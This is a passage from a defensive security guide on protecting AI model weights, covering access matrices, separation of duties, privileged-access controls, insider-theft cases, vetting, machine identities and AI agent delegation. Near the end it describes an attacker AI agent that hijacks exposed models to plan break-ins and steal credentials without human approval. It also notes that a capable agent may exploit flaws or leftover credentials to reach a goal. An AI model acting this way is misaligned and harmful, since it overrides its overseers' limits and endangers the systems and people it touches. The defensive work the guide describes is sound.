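| Administrators (10) | RW | RW | RW | RW | RW | RW | RW |
| Other staff (20) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Service accounts (30) | RW | RW | RW | RW | R | R | RW |

One set of permissions covers everything in the bucket, so a data engineer who needs to save training data can also overwrite the final weights, as can 117 other people.

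The company decides which rights to remove by checking who has used them. Suppose the logs show that 34 of the 180 people opened the final weights in the past 90 days. The other 146 can lose access at once with little disruption. The company then asks the 34 what they were doing. Fifteen were running standard tests and seven were moving files to servers, and programs can do both jobs. The remaining 12, all researchers, were running their own code on the weights to study or debug the model. Logs miss rare needs, such as recovery after a disk failure, so people must be able to request access.

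In the new design, A means that named people in the group may request temporary access, which ends automatically. U means that a program can have files decrypted without seeing the key, and M means managing the keys.

**After**

| Identity | Final weights | Checkpoints | Training data | Test data | Code | Keys | Prompt logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (76) | A | A | R | – | RW | – | – |
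| Evaluators (12) | – | – | – | RW | R | – | – |
| Data engineers (20) | – | – | A | – | RW | – | – |
| Product engineers (38) | – | – | – | – | RW | – | A |
| Security staff (24) | – | – | – | – | R | M | A |
| Administrators (10) | A | A | – | – | R | – | – |
| Other staff (20) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Training service | – | RW | R | – | R | U | – |
| Release service | RW | R | – | – | R | U | – |
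| Evaluation service | R | R | – | R | R | U | – |
| Model server | R | – | – | – | – | U | W |
| Data pipelines (8) | – | – | RW | – | R | U | – |
| Other service accounts (18) | – | – | – | – | R | – | – |

Three service identities can now read the final weights, and no person has standing access. The 12 researchers and 10 administrators may request access. That total of 22 people is probably low enough to satisfy even the strictest of RAND's experts.

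The design follows NIST (2026), a draft outline on predictive AI that suggests separate, unshared identities for training pipelines, model-serving programs and monitoring agents. The outline also suggests limiting each service account to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. It covers systems that predict, for example, when a machine will fail, but the advice applies just as well to a language model.

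The second table is accurate only if nobody can act as one of the three services. If the evaluation service ran whatever code researchers and evaluators submitted, those 88 people could read the weights through it. The service should therefore accept only reviewed test programs, and the 12 researchers who need to run their own code should do so in a separate, restricted environment. Google Cloud guards against the same problem by letting only the people responsible for a service start or change jobs that run under its identity.

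Outside evaluators and auditors need their own rows if the company uses them. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends giving outsiders as little access and data as possible, for a limited time. Most evaluators can send their tests to the evaluation service and receive the results. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) rates giving auditors access to weights, logs and infrastructure details as the highest security risk, but finds that without it they cannot give assurance about the model itself. The company could let an auditor watch an administrator run the checks, which reduces the risk but makes the auditor somewhat less independent.

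### Duties that different people should hold

Some rights are dangerous only in combination. Someone who trains a model and also approves its release can plant a flaw and ship it. Someone who controls both the stored files and their keys can read the weights, and anyone who can also edit the logs can hide the theft. The company therefore gives these duties to different people:

- **Training:** researchers produce checkpoints but cannot put one into service.
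- **Release:** four product engineers approve releases, two at a time, and the release service then copies the approved checkpoint.
- **Key custody:** four of the security staff manage the keys, also in pairs, and have no access to the encrypted files.
- **Log custody:** four other security staff keep the access logs and have no other rights in the matrix except reading code.

Administrators run the storage and the cluster but have no control over keys or logs. An administrator could steal the stored files only with help from two key custodians or by misusing a temporary grant. This separation is weaker on serving machines, where an administrator with a debug shell might copy decrypted weights from memory, so administrators must also request those shells.

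AWS has separate teams run its access control and access monitoring systems. In the example company, the key and log custodians have separate job titles, but both work in security. If the head of security could appoint members to both groups without anyone else's approval, he or she could undo the separation. A manager outside the security department should therefore approve changes to the log group.

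The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for two people to authorize sensitive operations on weights and keys, and sorts staff into five sensitivity levels according to their access. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must come from the highest level. The standard also quotes NIST's advice to consider rotating these duties, which makes collusion harder. Requiring two people slows these operations. If one of four custodians is on holiday and another is ill, both of the remaining two must be available.

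### What inventories usually miss

Old checkpoints stay in storage when nobody is responsible for deleting them. They show up as a gap between the inventory and the storage bill. If the inventory lists ten checkpoints totaling 50 terabytes, but the provider bills for 90 terabytes in the checkpoint store, the unlisted 40 terabytes could be eight forgotten checkpoints.

**Copies made for evaluation** are often created when someone puts the model on a test machine's own disk so that it loads faster, and they stay there after the test ends. The company can find them by looking for large directories on machines with no current job, and for storage volumes that no job is using. At SL2, RAND already requires companies either to block unapproved copies or to search for them regularly. The search is especially important after a redesign, because removing 180 people's access does not delete the copies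 they have already made.

**Quantized versions** store each weight with fewer bits so that the model costs less to run. If the company's terabyte of weights uses 16 bits per weight, a 4-bit version takes only 250 gigabytes and may still perform well. A search for terabyte-sized directories would miss it, and so would a search for the original's hash, because the contents differ. The company should search for model file formats and set a much lower size threshold. RAND advises assuming that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size, which here is 100 gigabytes. Letting only the release service make quantized versions also helps, because they then go straight into the protected store.

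Comparing the access lists with the current payroll reveals **departed staff** who are still listed. Disabling a person's login is not enough if the access rules still contain their name. According to the Kubernetes documentation, an attacker who can create an account with a deleted user's name inherits all the rights still assigned to that name. Service accounts that the person set up may also stay active with no owner. AWS updates its permission groups automatically when employees leave or change roles. The example company should do the same, since a researcher who moves to the product team no longer needs a researcher's rights.

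## Controlling privileged access for staff

At the example company, 10 administrators and 12 researchers may request temporary access to the final weights. Suppose a serving machine keeps crashing, and an administrator asks for a root shell, which is a command line with unlimited rights over that machine. The decrypted weights are in the machine's memory.

The safest way to repair a machine is to remove the model weights first. The administrator can take the machine out of service, delete any local copy of the model and restart the machine to clear its memory. These steps are enough for replacing a disk or updating a driver. Some faults appear only while the model is running, and only those justify a session on the live machine. For these, the company uses just-in-time access, granting the right on request for a short period, after which software removes it.

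### Login and device

The administrator logs in with a hardware key, a small device that holds a secret and never releases it. The key signs each login with a signature that works only for the website requesting it, so a fake login page gets nothing an attacker can reuse. Codes sent by text message or shown in an app cost less, but an attacker can trick someone into typing a code into a fake page and relay it to the real one within seconds. Passkeys stored on a phone or laptop protect against fake pages just as well as hardware keys. They are also harder to lose, because many services copy them between a person's devices, but an attacker who takes over the account used for copying may get the passkey too. The company has only ten administrators, so it can easily afford hardware keys.

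Each administrator needs a spare security key so that losing one doesn't require a call to the help desk. An attacker who can persuade the help desk to register a new key doesn't need to steal one, so the company should replace keys only in person.

A hardware key doesn't help if the laptop is already infected, because the attacker can wait for the login and then use the open session. The company should accept requests only from managed devices, which it configures and updates itself, each identified by a certificate held in a security chip. Letting staff use their own laptops saves money and is more convenient, but the company then knows little about what else is running on those laptops. The strictest option is a second laptop used only for administration, with no email or web browsing, since malicious software usually arrives through those. Carrying two laptops is inconvenient but worthwhile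 for people who can open a shell on machines that hold the weights, while researchers who never access the weight files can manage with one.

### Reason and approval

The administrator then states a reason. A free-text box is quick to fill in, but people soon learn to enter a generic reason such as "debugging". Linking the request to a repair ticket takes slightly longer but lets software check that the machine is failing and that this administrator is assigned to fix it. The approver can also read the ticket, and a later reviewer can compare it with what the administrator did.

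There are several ways to approve the request:

- Software can approve it if the ticket is open and the administrator is on duty. This works at three in the morning, but an attacker who can create a convincing fault gets in.
- A manager can approve it. Managers have the authority to refuse, but many could not tell a sensible repair from a strange one.
- Another administrator can approve it. A colleague understands the work, but may be reluctant to question a friend who will be approving the colleague's own request next week.

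For access to a live serving machine, the company should require approval from another administrator, selected by the system. Automatic approval is enough for ordinary machines without weights, and it reduces the number of requests that people have to read.

Dual authorization means that the system cannot carry out an action unless two authorized people approve it. An emailed approval does not count if the administrator could have gone ahead without it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests enforcing the rule either through an approval workflow or by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. A workflow is easier to run and change, but whoever controls the workflow software can bypass it. Splitting the key removes that weakness but slows every operation, so it suits master keys better than routine repairs.

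### Credential and session

After approval, the administrator needs a credential that the serving machine will accept. Many companies keep administrative passwords in a credential vault, a server that stores secrets and records who takes them out. The vault can show the password to the administrator and change it after use, or it can log the administrator in without revealing the password, so the administrator can't write it down or share it. A newer approach replaces the stored password with a certificate from a signing service. The certificate works for this person on this machine for two hours, so a stolen copy is useless after that.

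Certificates are better where the equipment accepts them. Network switches and the small controllers that can restart a server often accept only passwords, so the company still needs a vault to store those passwords. Whoever runs the vault or the signing service can impersonate any administrator, so the administrators should not control either one. At the example company, the four key custodians in the security department run both.

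A privileged session passes through a gateway that records it. A log of commands is compact and easy to search, but when someone runs a script, it may show only the script's name. A full screen recording shows more but takes far longer to review. A colleague watching live can stop a theft in progress, which neither kind of record can do, but this takes up a second person's time. The company might record the screen in every session and require a live observer when an engineer needs to copy memory from a machine with model weights loaded, for example to diagnose a crash.

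The gateway has to store its recordings away from the machine being repaired, because a user with a root shell can alter any file on that machine. The recordings may contain customers' prompts, so the four log custodians hold them and nobody else can browse them. The network must also refuse administrative connections that bypass the gateway, or an attacker will use one.

### Removal and review

An administrator's temporary access ends after two hours. A timer is more reliable than asking people to hand access back, because they rarely notice access they no longer need. However, many systems check a certificate only at login, so an open session can continue after the certificate expires. The gateway therefore also has to close the session when the time runs out. The administrator may still have left behind a new account or a scheduled job. Reinstalling the machine from a clean image after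 each live repair removes most such changes, and serving machines are usually similar enough to automate this.

The next day, a log custodian compares the ticket with the recording. At 25 sessions a week of up to two hours each, nobody will watch all of it. If the custodian picks five sessions at random each week, the chance of reviewing at least one of a thief's sessions is 89 percent if the thief needs ten, but only 20 percent if the thief needs one. One session may be enough to copy the weights, because a terabyte takes about 13 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second. Software should therefore flag every session that read large files, opened an unexpected connection or created an account, and the custodian should review all of those and a random sample of the rest.

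### What shorter access and a second approval are worth

If ten administrators all hold their rights permanently, an attacker who steals any one login can use those rights at any hour. The weekly exposure is 10 × 168 = 1,680 account-hours. If the administrators instead receive temporary rights, through 25 two-hour grants a week between them, the exposure falls to 50 account-hours, a reduction of 97 percent.

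That figure slightly overstates the benefit of just-in-time access, because an attacker who controls an administrator's account can also request a grant. Reducing the hours of privileged access helps only if a person or an automated rule would refuse the attacker's request.

Requiring a second person for access to the weights can greatly reduce the risk from compromised accounts. Suppose each of ten administrators has a 1 percent chance per year of losing control of their account, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 percent. The chance that exactly one does is 10 × 0.01 × 0.99^9, or 9.1 percent. Subtracting the unrounded figures leaves a 0.43 percent chance that two or more do. The company's yearly risk is therefore 9.6 percent if one account is enough to reach the weights, and about 22 times lower if it takes two.

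The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that administrators are compromised independently. Ten administrators read the same messages, use the same laptops and log in through the same service, so one good phishing campaign or one flaw in the login system could compromise several of them. Approvers also get tired and may miss a malicious request. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions, with each administrator's own risk held at 1 percent.

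| Assumption | Yearly risk if one account is enough | Yearly risk with dual authorization |
|---|---|---|
| All ten risks are independent | 9.6% | 0.43% |
| Half of each person's risk comes from one event that hits everyone | 5.4% | 0.61% |
| All of the risk comes from such an event | 1% | 1% |
| Independent risks, but approvers accept one malicious request in five unread | 9.6% | 2.3% |

Careless approval does the most damage. An approver who sees 40 requests a day will stop reading them, which is the best reason to send only the dangerous ones to a person. The company can also test its approvers by occasionally submitting a request they should refuse, such as a repair to a machine that is working normally.

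The model does not apply to collusion, because a dishonest administrator chooses an accomplice rather than finding one by chance. If the system assigns the approver at random, an administrator with one accomplice among the other nine administrators has a one-in-nine chance of getting that person. The administrator could cancel and resubmit the request until the accomplice is assigned, so the system should flag repeated cancellations.

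The 0.43 percent figure overstates the risk in one respect. It counts any two accounts stolen in the same year, but an attacker must hold both at once to use them together. A company that detects the first theft and cuts off the attacker's access within days therefore faces a lower risk.

### Emergencies

Emergency ("break-glass") accounts give administrators access when the approval system itself fails, perhaps in the same outage they are trying to fix. Such an account must not depend on the systems it is used to repair, so its credential might be a hardware key in a safe.

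A single sealed credential is the quickest option to use but also the easiest to misuse. Keeping the key in one person's safe and the PIN in another's preserves the two-person rule, but access fails if either person is unreachable. A third design, suited to systems where delay is dangerous, lets anyone on duty in without approval and immediately alerts everyone in the security department. In guidance reproduced in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, NIST advises organizations to consider the risk of requiring dual authorization when public safety demands an immediate response.

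For the example company, an outage of the model service would cost money but is unlikely to endanger anyone, so the split credential is the better choice. It should give access to the approval system and the cluster controls but not the keys to the weights. Any one administrator, however, should be able to isolate a machine from the network alone, because a delay would help the thief. A malicious administrator could interrupt the service this way, but colleagues would notice at once and could reverse it.

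After each use, the custodians change the credential and review everything the user did. The company should also rehearse the emergency procedure. A credential that nobody has tried for two years may no longer work, and administrators who suspect this will set up their own access without telling anyone.

### Leavers and periodic reviews

Waiting until an employee's last day to restrict their access is risky, because they choose when to resign and can copy files beforehand. Some companies cut off all access as soon as someone gives notice. This protects the files from then on, but it prevents a proper handover and gives staff who expect it a reason to take what they want before resigning. The example company can instead remove the person's right to request access to weights or keys on the day they give notice, but let them keep ordinary email and documents. That day, a log custodian also reviews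 the person's large transfers over the past year, or as far back as the logs go if that is less.

In October 2026, OpenAI alleged that a former employee had sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched the device to Apple (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*). Apple denies the claims and says its own review found no evidence for them (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts*). Apple had sued OpenAI and former employees in July over alleged theft of its intellectual property, so both companies have an interest in how the dispute is portrayed.

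Staff accumulate access rights as they change projects. In a periodic access review, a reviewer checks whether each right is still necessary. Managers usually do this because they know who does what, but a manager who can approve a list of 60 rights with one click will tend to do so. Data owners have more reason to refuse but know less about each person's job. Whoever does the review, the list should show when each person last used each right, and any right that nobody confirms should lapse.

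Just-in-time access makes the review much shorter. Nobody at the example company has permanent access to the weights, so the reviewer only has to check whether each of the 22 people should still be able to request temporary access. For a list this short, a review every three months would be reasonable, twice as often as the European code of practice requires. The list of people who can edit the approval rules needs the same review, since anyone on it could add people to the list of 22.

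### How Linwei Ding took files from Google

The best-documented insider case at an AI developer involved no special privileges. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centers, and his job authorized him to see the confidential designs he later took. They covered Google's AI chips, its networking, and the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer, but did not include model weights.

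The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that between May 2022 and May 2023, Ding copied material from Google's files into the Apple Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files, and uploaded more than 1,000 of them from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account.

Google had many of the safeguards described above. It required two-factor login and recognized devices, limited sensitive documents to staff whose work related to them, and logged transfers to outside storage. None of these measures stops an authorized employee from taking data with an authorized laptop. Google also ran data loss prevention software, which monitors outgoing transfers for confidential material. Prosecutors say that using Apple Notes helped Ding evade immediate detection, presumably because the resulting PDFs no longer resembled the original files.

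Other checks relied on employees' honesty. Ding's contract barred outside work that competed with Google's business, and Google told staff to report remote work from abroad. According to the indictment, he did not tell Google about a job offer from one Chinese company or about founding another. While he was in China in December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on three days, at Ding's request, so that he would appear to be at work. This was a kind of collusion, though the colleague may have thought it a harmless favor.

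Google had a good chance to find the whole theft that same month. It noticed new uploads to a second personal account, and on December 8 an investigator questioned Ding. He said he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google did not discover the earlier uploads until about December 29, after it learned that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It did not suspend his network access until then, three days after he had resigned. Trial evidence summarized in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* showed that Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, which was after he signed the statement.

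The logs that exposed Ding already existed on December 8. A company that catches someone moving files should therefore suspend the account and search the person's full history before it accepts an explanation. Stricter approval for administrators would have made no difference, because Ding needed only access to documents.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The defense had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, but upheld the theft counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On September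 1 the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and in October the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

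The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet it went unnoticed for more than 18 months at a company with far more security staff than most. A competent thief would presumably be harder to detect, and a sentence of under a year is unlikely to deter one.

### A recorder in a meeting room

In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI product engineer with bugging the company. They allege, but have not proven, that he hid a recording device inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room to capture confidential talk about OpenAI's technology (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*). He had worked there since 2025 (Carter, 2026, *OpenAI worker terminated after recording device found at company*). A court filing shows that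 he had a one-way ticket out of the United States (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). A court later ordered him to stay in custody.

If they are true, the engineer didn't need an account to collect secrets, and no computer access rule would have stopped him. The company would have needed to sweep its meeting rooms and restrict who could enter them. Ding, too, had booked a one-way flight before anyone at Google knew. Employers don't normally see their staff's travel bookings, so in both cases the company couldn't see the clearest warning.

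### Vetting and graded clearance

Companies can vet people before giving them access. Under the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, staff at all five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, fill in a detailed background form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. Higher levels have stricter requirements.

| Level | Obligations | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Standard confidentiality agreement, acknowledgment of monitoring | Periodic criminal record checks and account audits |
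| SenL-3 | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs | Closer monitoring than at SenL-2 |
| SenL-4 | Also give notice of travel and acknowledge dual authorization | Also interviews with the employee and with references |
| SenL-5 (weight custodians) | Also follow custodian rules and accept restrictions after leaving | The same interviews, and intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems |

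The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and whenever monitoring raises a concern. Ding's case shows why repetition matters. Prosecutors date his first upload to three years after he joined, so a check at hiring would have found no theft and perhaps nothing at all. On a 13-month cycle, screenings would have fallen in August 2022, two months after the first emails about the job in China, and in September 2023, when he was running his own company there. A search of business records might have found the company, but the form alone probably would not have, since he had already concealed both jobs from Google.

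The standard also calls for an insider threat program that includes staff from security, personnel, legal and physical security, and can suspend someone's access when warning signs appear. NIST says there is compelling evidence that some insider crimes follow visible problems at work, such as long-running resentment or conflicts with colleagues. It also warns that using personnel records raises serious privacy concerns, and recommends involving lawyers. Because most resentful employees steal nothing, such signs can justify checking the logs more closely but not accusing someone.

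Advocates of private vetting concede that it has limits. A company cannot consult intelligence files, and the standard does not settle whether any private process is good enough against a determined state. The standard suggests that companies may need classified contracts, information sharing or new legislation.

The example company doesn't need all five levels. It should thoroughly check 34 people, or 17 percent of its staff, and repeat the check every year or so. These are the 22 people who may request the weights, the four key custodians, the four log custodians and the four engineers who approve releases. A basic check at hiring is enough for the other 166.

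### The cost to trust and hiring

Many researchers understandably dislike having their work recorded and their backgrounds vetted. Recording implies that the company suspects them, and the company could use the records to identify critics or measure individual productivity. Questions about foreign relatives and travel most affect immigrants, who make up much of the field. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that in 2023 about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It warns that treating every foreign national as a presumed risk would push talent toward competitors abroad, especially China.

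Those figures show how much a laboratory could lose, not how many people would leave over a background check. Still, a company of 200 would lose a lot if three of its best researchers left over checks that might never catch anyone.

Just Security replies that vetting should depend on what a person can reach. Most employees would be checked only for immigration status and against government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models or run weapons-related evaluations would face a review of substantive foreign contacts, such as continuing business ties or regular travel. Only the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would need anything like a government clearance. US rules on military technology are already similar in that nationality alone does not bar a person from access.

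Foreign staff may also be worse off without vetting if the alternative is a ban based on nationality. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and Anthropic's foreign employees could not use them for more than two weeks. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American laboratories from the most advanced models altogether. A laboratory that can show how it vets individuals is better placed to argue against such a ban.

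California law complicates the graded approach. Most leading American laboratories have their headquarters in the state, which requires an employer that commissions an outside investigation of someone to disclose its nature and scope, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. A witness before the US Senate argued that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company cannot sensibly show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Just Security proposes that the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. That would solve the company's legal problem, but an employee who loses access because of a secret file has little chance of correcting mistakes in it. A company that uses such recommendations should at least let the employee appeal to someone who can read the file.

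The complaint about monitoring is easier to answer, because the company can monitor the weights more closely than it monitors people. At the example company, the gateway records only privileged sessions, which involve at most 22 people. Managers cannot open the recordings, and the company can commit in writing not to use them to judge performance. The recordings also protect honest administrators. If weights leak, the ten people with root access will be the first suspects, and a complete record is the quickest way for the innocent ones to clear their names.

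## Giving training jobs, model servers and AI agents their own limited identities

A thief who cannot get past the checks on the example company's staff can look for a program with the same access. A program proves what it is with a machine identity, which is an account or certificate, because it cannot carry a hardware key or explain a request to a colleague. Before the redesign, the company had 30 service accounts that could read every file in the shared bucket. Suppose each one used an access key that an engineer had created three years earlier and pasted into a configuration file.

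### Why shared accounts and permanent keys cause trouble

Anyone who holds such a key can use it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the agency's identity specialists, points out that the key does not prove identity and usually gives access to everything a service offers. It also tends to turn up unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, and any copy works until someone replaces the key.

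Sharing an account makes its key harder to replace. If eight data pipelines use one account, an engineer who wants to change its key must first find every place where the pipelines store it, and will break any pipeline they miss. People therefore put off changing the key. The shared account also needs the combined rights of all eight pipelines, and its log entries don't show which pipeline opened a file.

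Keys for model-sharing sites leak in the same way. In December 2023, the security company Lasso Security reported finding more than 1,600 working Hugging Face access tokens in public code. The tokens gave access to the accounts of more than 700 organizations. Some allowed writing as well as reading, so anyone who found one could have replaced a model that other people download. In May 2024, Hugging Face disclosed that someone might have read secrets that users had stored with their hosted applications, and it revoked some of the tokens among those secrets. The harm from such a leak depends on what the token allows, and a token that can only read a single public model gives a thief nothing useful.

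### How a training job proves what it is

A program can also prove its identity by where and how it runs, without storing a secret. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for doing this, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Suppose a researcher submits training run 42, which needs dataset 7:

1. The scheduler checks that the researcher may start training jobs, places the job on a machine and labels it "run 42". The researcher cannot choose the label.
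2. The job starts without a password or key. It contacts a small helper program on the same machine. The helper has already proved to a central identity server that the machine belongs to the company, for example with a security chip.
3. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling. It then asks the cluster software which job that process belongs to and which container image it came from.
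4. If the answers match a registered identity, the identity server signs a certificate that names run 42 and expires in an hour.
5. The job presents the certificate to the storage system and proves that it holds the matching private key, without sending the key. The storage system checks the signature, the expiry time and the name. Its own rules then let run 42 read dataset 7 and write to one checkpoint folder.

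Many cloud storage services don't accept these certificates directly. In that case, the job exchanges its certificate for a temporary storage credential with the same limits.

A training job needs read access as well as write access, because it has to load its latest checkpoint to resume after a crash. It doesn't need to delete or overwrite older checkpoints, and the storage system should block both actions so that a faulty or hijacked job cannot destroy weeks of work.

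Short certificate lifetimes make training depend on the identity server. SPIRE normally renews a certificate halfway through its life. With one-hour certificates, a run like Lablup's, which used 60 machines over 55 days, would need about 158,000 renewals, and machines would start losing access to storage if the identity server failed for more than half an hour. With four-hour certificates, machines could keep working through an outage of at least two hours, but a thief who copied a certificate and its private key could also use them for longer. Four hours seems a fair compromise for training.

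An attacker who controls the job itself can keep obtaining new certificates for as long as the job runs. Only the job's narrow rights then limit the damage, which for a training job can still be large. Run 42 can reach only one dataset and its own checkpoints, but late in training those checkpoints are nearly as valuable as the finished model.

The list of registered identities also needs protection, because anyone who can edit it can give their own program any other program's name. At the example company, the four key custodians should control the list, and two of them should have to approve each change to the rules.

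### Kubernetes service accounts and secret stores

Kubernetes has a simpler built-in alternative. A job's configuration names a service account, and Kubernetes puts a signed token in a file that the job can read. The token identifies the account, the namespace, the job and the service that should accept it. The cloud provider checks the signature against the cluster's public key and returns a temporary storage credential. The scheduler can separate runs by creating an account for each run and deleting it afterwards.

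In older versions of Kubernetes, service account tokens never expired. Newer versions usually replace them about every hour, and the cluster rejects a token once its job has ended. But an outside service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept the token until it expires. Some clusters also extend the default tokens to as long as a year so that older programs keep working. Administrators should therefore check the expiry date on a real token.

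The token is sent over the network, unlike the private key behind a SPIFFE certificate, so a log that records the request may contain a usable copy of the token. The example company has only one cluster, so service accounts are probably good enough to start with. SPIFFE becomes worth the extra work when jobs run in several clusters or clouds, because the same identity can work in all of them.

Some systems, such as a data supplier's download service, accept only a password or a fixed key. A secret store keeps these credentials in one place. A program logs in to the store with its own token, and the store checks which secrets that identity may read, returns the requested secret and records the request. For a database, the store can create a new user with a random password for each job and delete the user an hour later. Kubernetes can also store credentials in objects called Secrets, but by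 default it keeps them unencrypted in the cluster's database.

A program that holds a fixed key can leak it. To prevent this, the company can put a proxy between the program and the supplier. The program sends its request without the key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request. An intruder in the program can then use the key temporarily through the proxy but cannot copy it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises outside organizations that test its models for hacking ability to keep API keys outside the test environment, which protects the keys in a similar way.

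### The release pipeline and the model server

The release service needs broader permissions than a training job because it writes the final weights. It uses them only a few times a month, so the company can tie them to an approval. After a checkpoint passes its tests, two of the four release engineers sign an approval containing the hash of its weights. The release service presents the approval along with its own credential. For the next hour, storage lets it read that checkpoint and write one new version. An attacker who hijacks the service when no approval is active can't use it to open anything in storage.

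The service drops the optimizer state, so a hash of the whole checkpoint would not match the released file. The evaluators have to hash the weights separately so that anyone can confirm customers are getting the weights that passed evaluation.

The build pipeline that delivers the servers' code also needs an identity. Many code-hosting services can issue each pipeline run a token that names the repository and branch it came from. The company should let a run publish server software only if its token names the reviewed main branch of the server's own repository. A rule that checked only for the company's name would accept a run from any of the company's repositories, and 134 people at the example company can write code.

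When a model server starts, it identifies itself the same way a training job does, and storage also checks that it is running an approved image. Storage then lets it read one version of the model for 30 minutes, which is ample time to load the weights. The server doesn't need the files again until it restarts. An intruder who breaks in a week later cannot use the expired credential to download the weights, although they are still in the server's memory. Each server has its own identity, so the log shows which machine read the files and when. A second read without a restart should trigger an alarm.

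Anthropic, a leading developer, added some of these protections late. It says that in April 2026 it began a company-wide security effort, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and began requiring internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic hasn't published how many accounts it removed, so outsiders can't tell how much the effort reduced the risk.

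### Servers that check no identity at all

Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work across many machines, has accepted jobs from anyone who can reach its control interface. Its maintainers consider this a design choice because they intend Ray only for tightly controlled networks. They tell users to enforce security outside the Ray cluster, but many don't. In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had compromised thousands of exposed servers in a campaign it named ShadowRay.

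*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a larger campaign by different attackers. They found open servers by sending jobs across the internet with a command to contact an address they controlled, and seeing which servers did. They then used Ray's scheduler to run their software on every machine in a cluster. The software mined cryptocurrency and searched for Amazon cloud credentials. To avoid attention, it used only about 60 percent of the processors. Infected machines fetched updates every 15 minutes, and the attackers also removed rival groups' mining software.

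Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo count more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. They confirmed only some of these servers as vulnerable or compromised, and others were decoys that researchers had set up.

An intruder who runs a job on the Ray cluster visibly steals computing time, but the job may also inherit the cluster's identity. If that identity can read every dataset and checkpoint, so can the intruder. The example company should therefore run a separate Ray cluster for each project, give each cluster access only to its project's files, and put a gateway in front of each cluster that rejects anyone without a valid credential.

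Attackers also look for exposed model servers. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that the security company Symantec caught that summer with a decoy server. The agent connects to an unprotected model and uses it to plan break-ins, so the model's owner pays for the computing. Its instructions allow up to 100,000 steps without human approval and include stealing databases and credentials. The operators sent the decoy their entire prompt, apparently expecting a real model to carry it out.

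The decoy recorded more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were searches for model servers, attempts to use stolen keys, or probes for configuration files. These figures show how quickly an unprotected server would attract such requests, but they don't measure how many real servers the agent took over.

Connections between models and their tools can also lack authentication. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an AI model to reach outside data and software. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) cites a scan by the security company Knostic that found more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet without authentication. The early specification did not include authentication, and a March 2025 revision made it optional.

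### Whose identity an AI agent should use

An engineer can list in advance every file a training job needs. It is much harder to list what an AI agent will need to write code and run experiments, because the agent chooses its next step based on what it finds. When one approach fails, a capable agent tries another, and NIST's specialists warn that this may include exploiting a flaw or using a credential someone left behind.

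The easiest option is to run the agent under the researcher's own login. The agent can then do everything the researcher can, and the logs don't show which of them took an action. At the example company, an agent working for one of the 12 researchers who are allowed to request the weights could request them too.

The company could instead give all its research agents one account of their own. This separates agents from people in the logs, but it lets people bypass the access matrix. If the account can read the training data, an evaluator who isn't allowed to see that data can ask an agent to summarize it.

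Delegation avoids both problems. The agent has its own identity, and for each task it receives a token that names both the agent and the person it is working for. The token permits only actions that both are allowed to take. OAuth, the standard that lets an app read someone's calendar without needing their password, already supports such tokens.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test a new learning rate. The researcher is allowed to read all training data, change code and request the model weights, but the company allows research agents only to read assigned datasets, write to their own code branches and start small jobs. The agent's token therefore lets it read dataset 7, write to one branch and use up to eight GPUs for the next hour. The agent cannot request the weights, because no research agent is allowed to. If the agent passes part of the work to another agent, it can pass on some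 of these rights but cannot add any.

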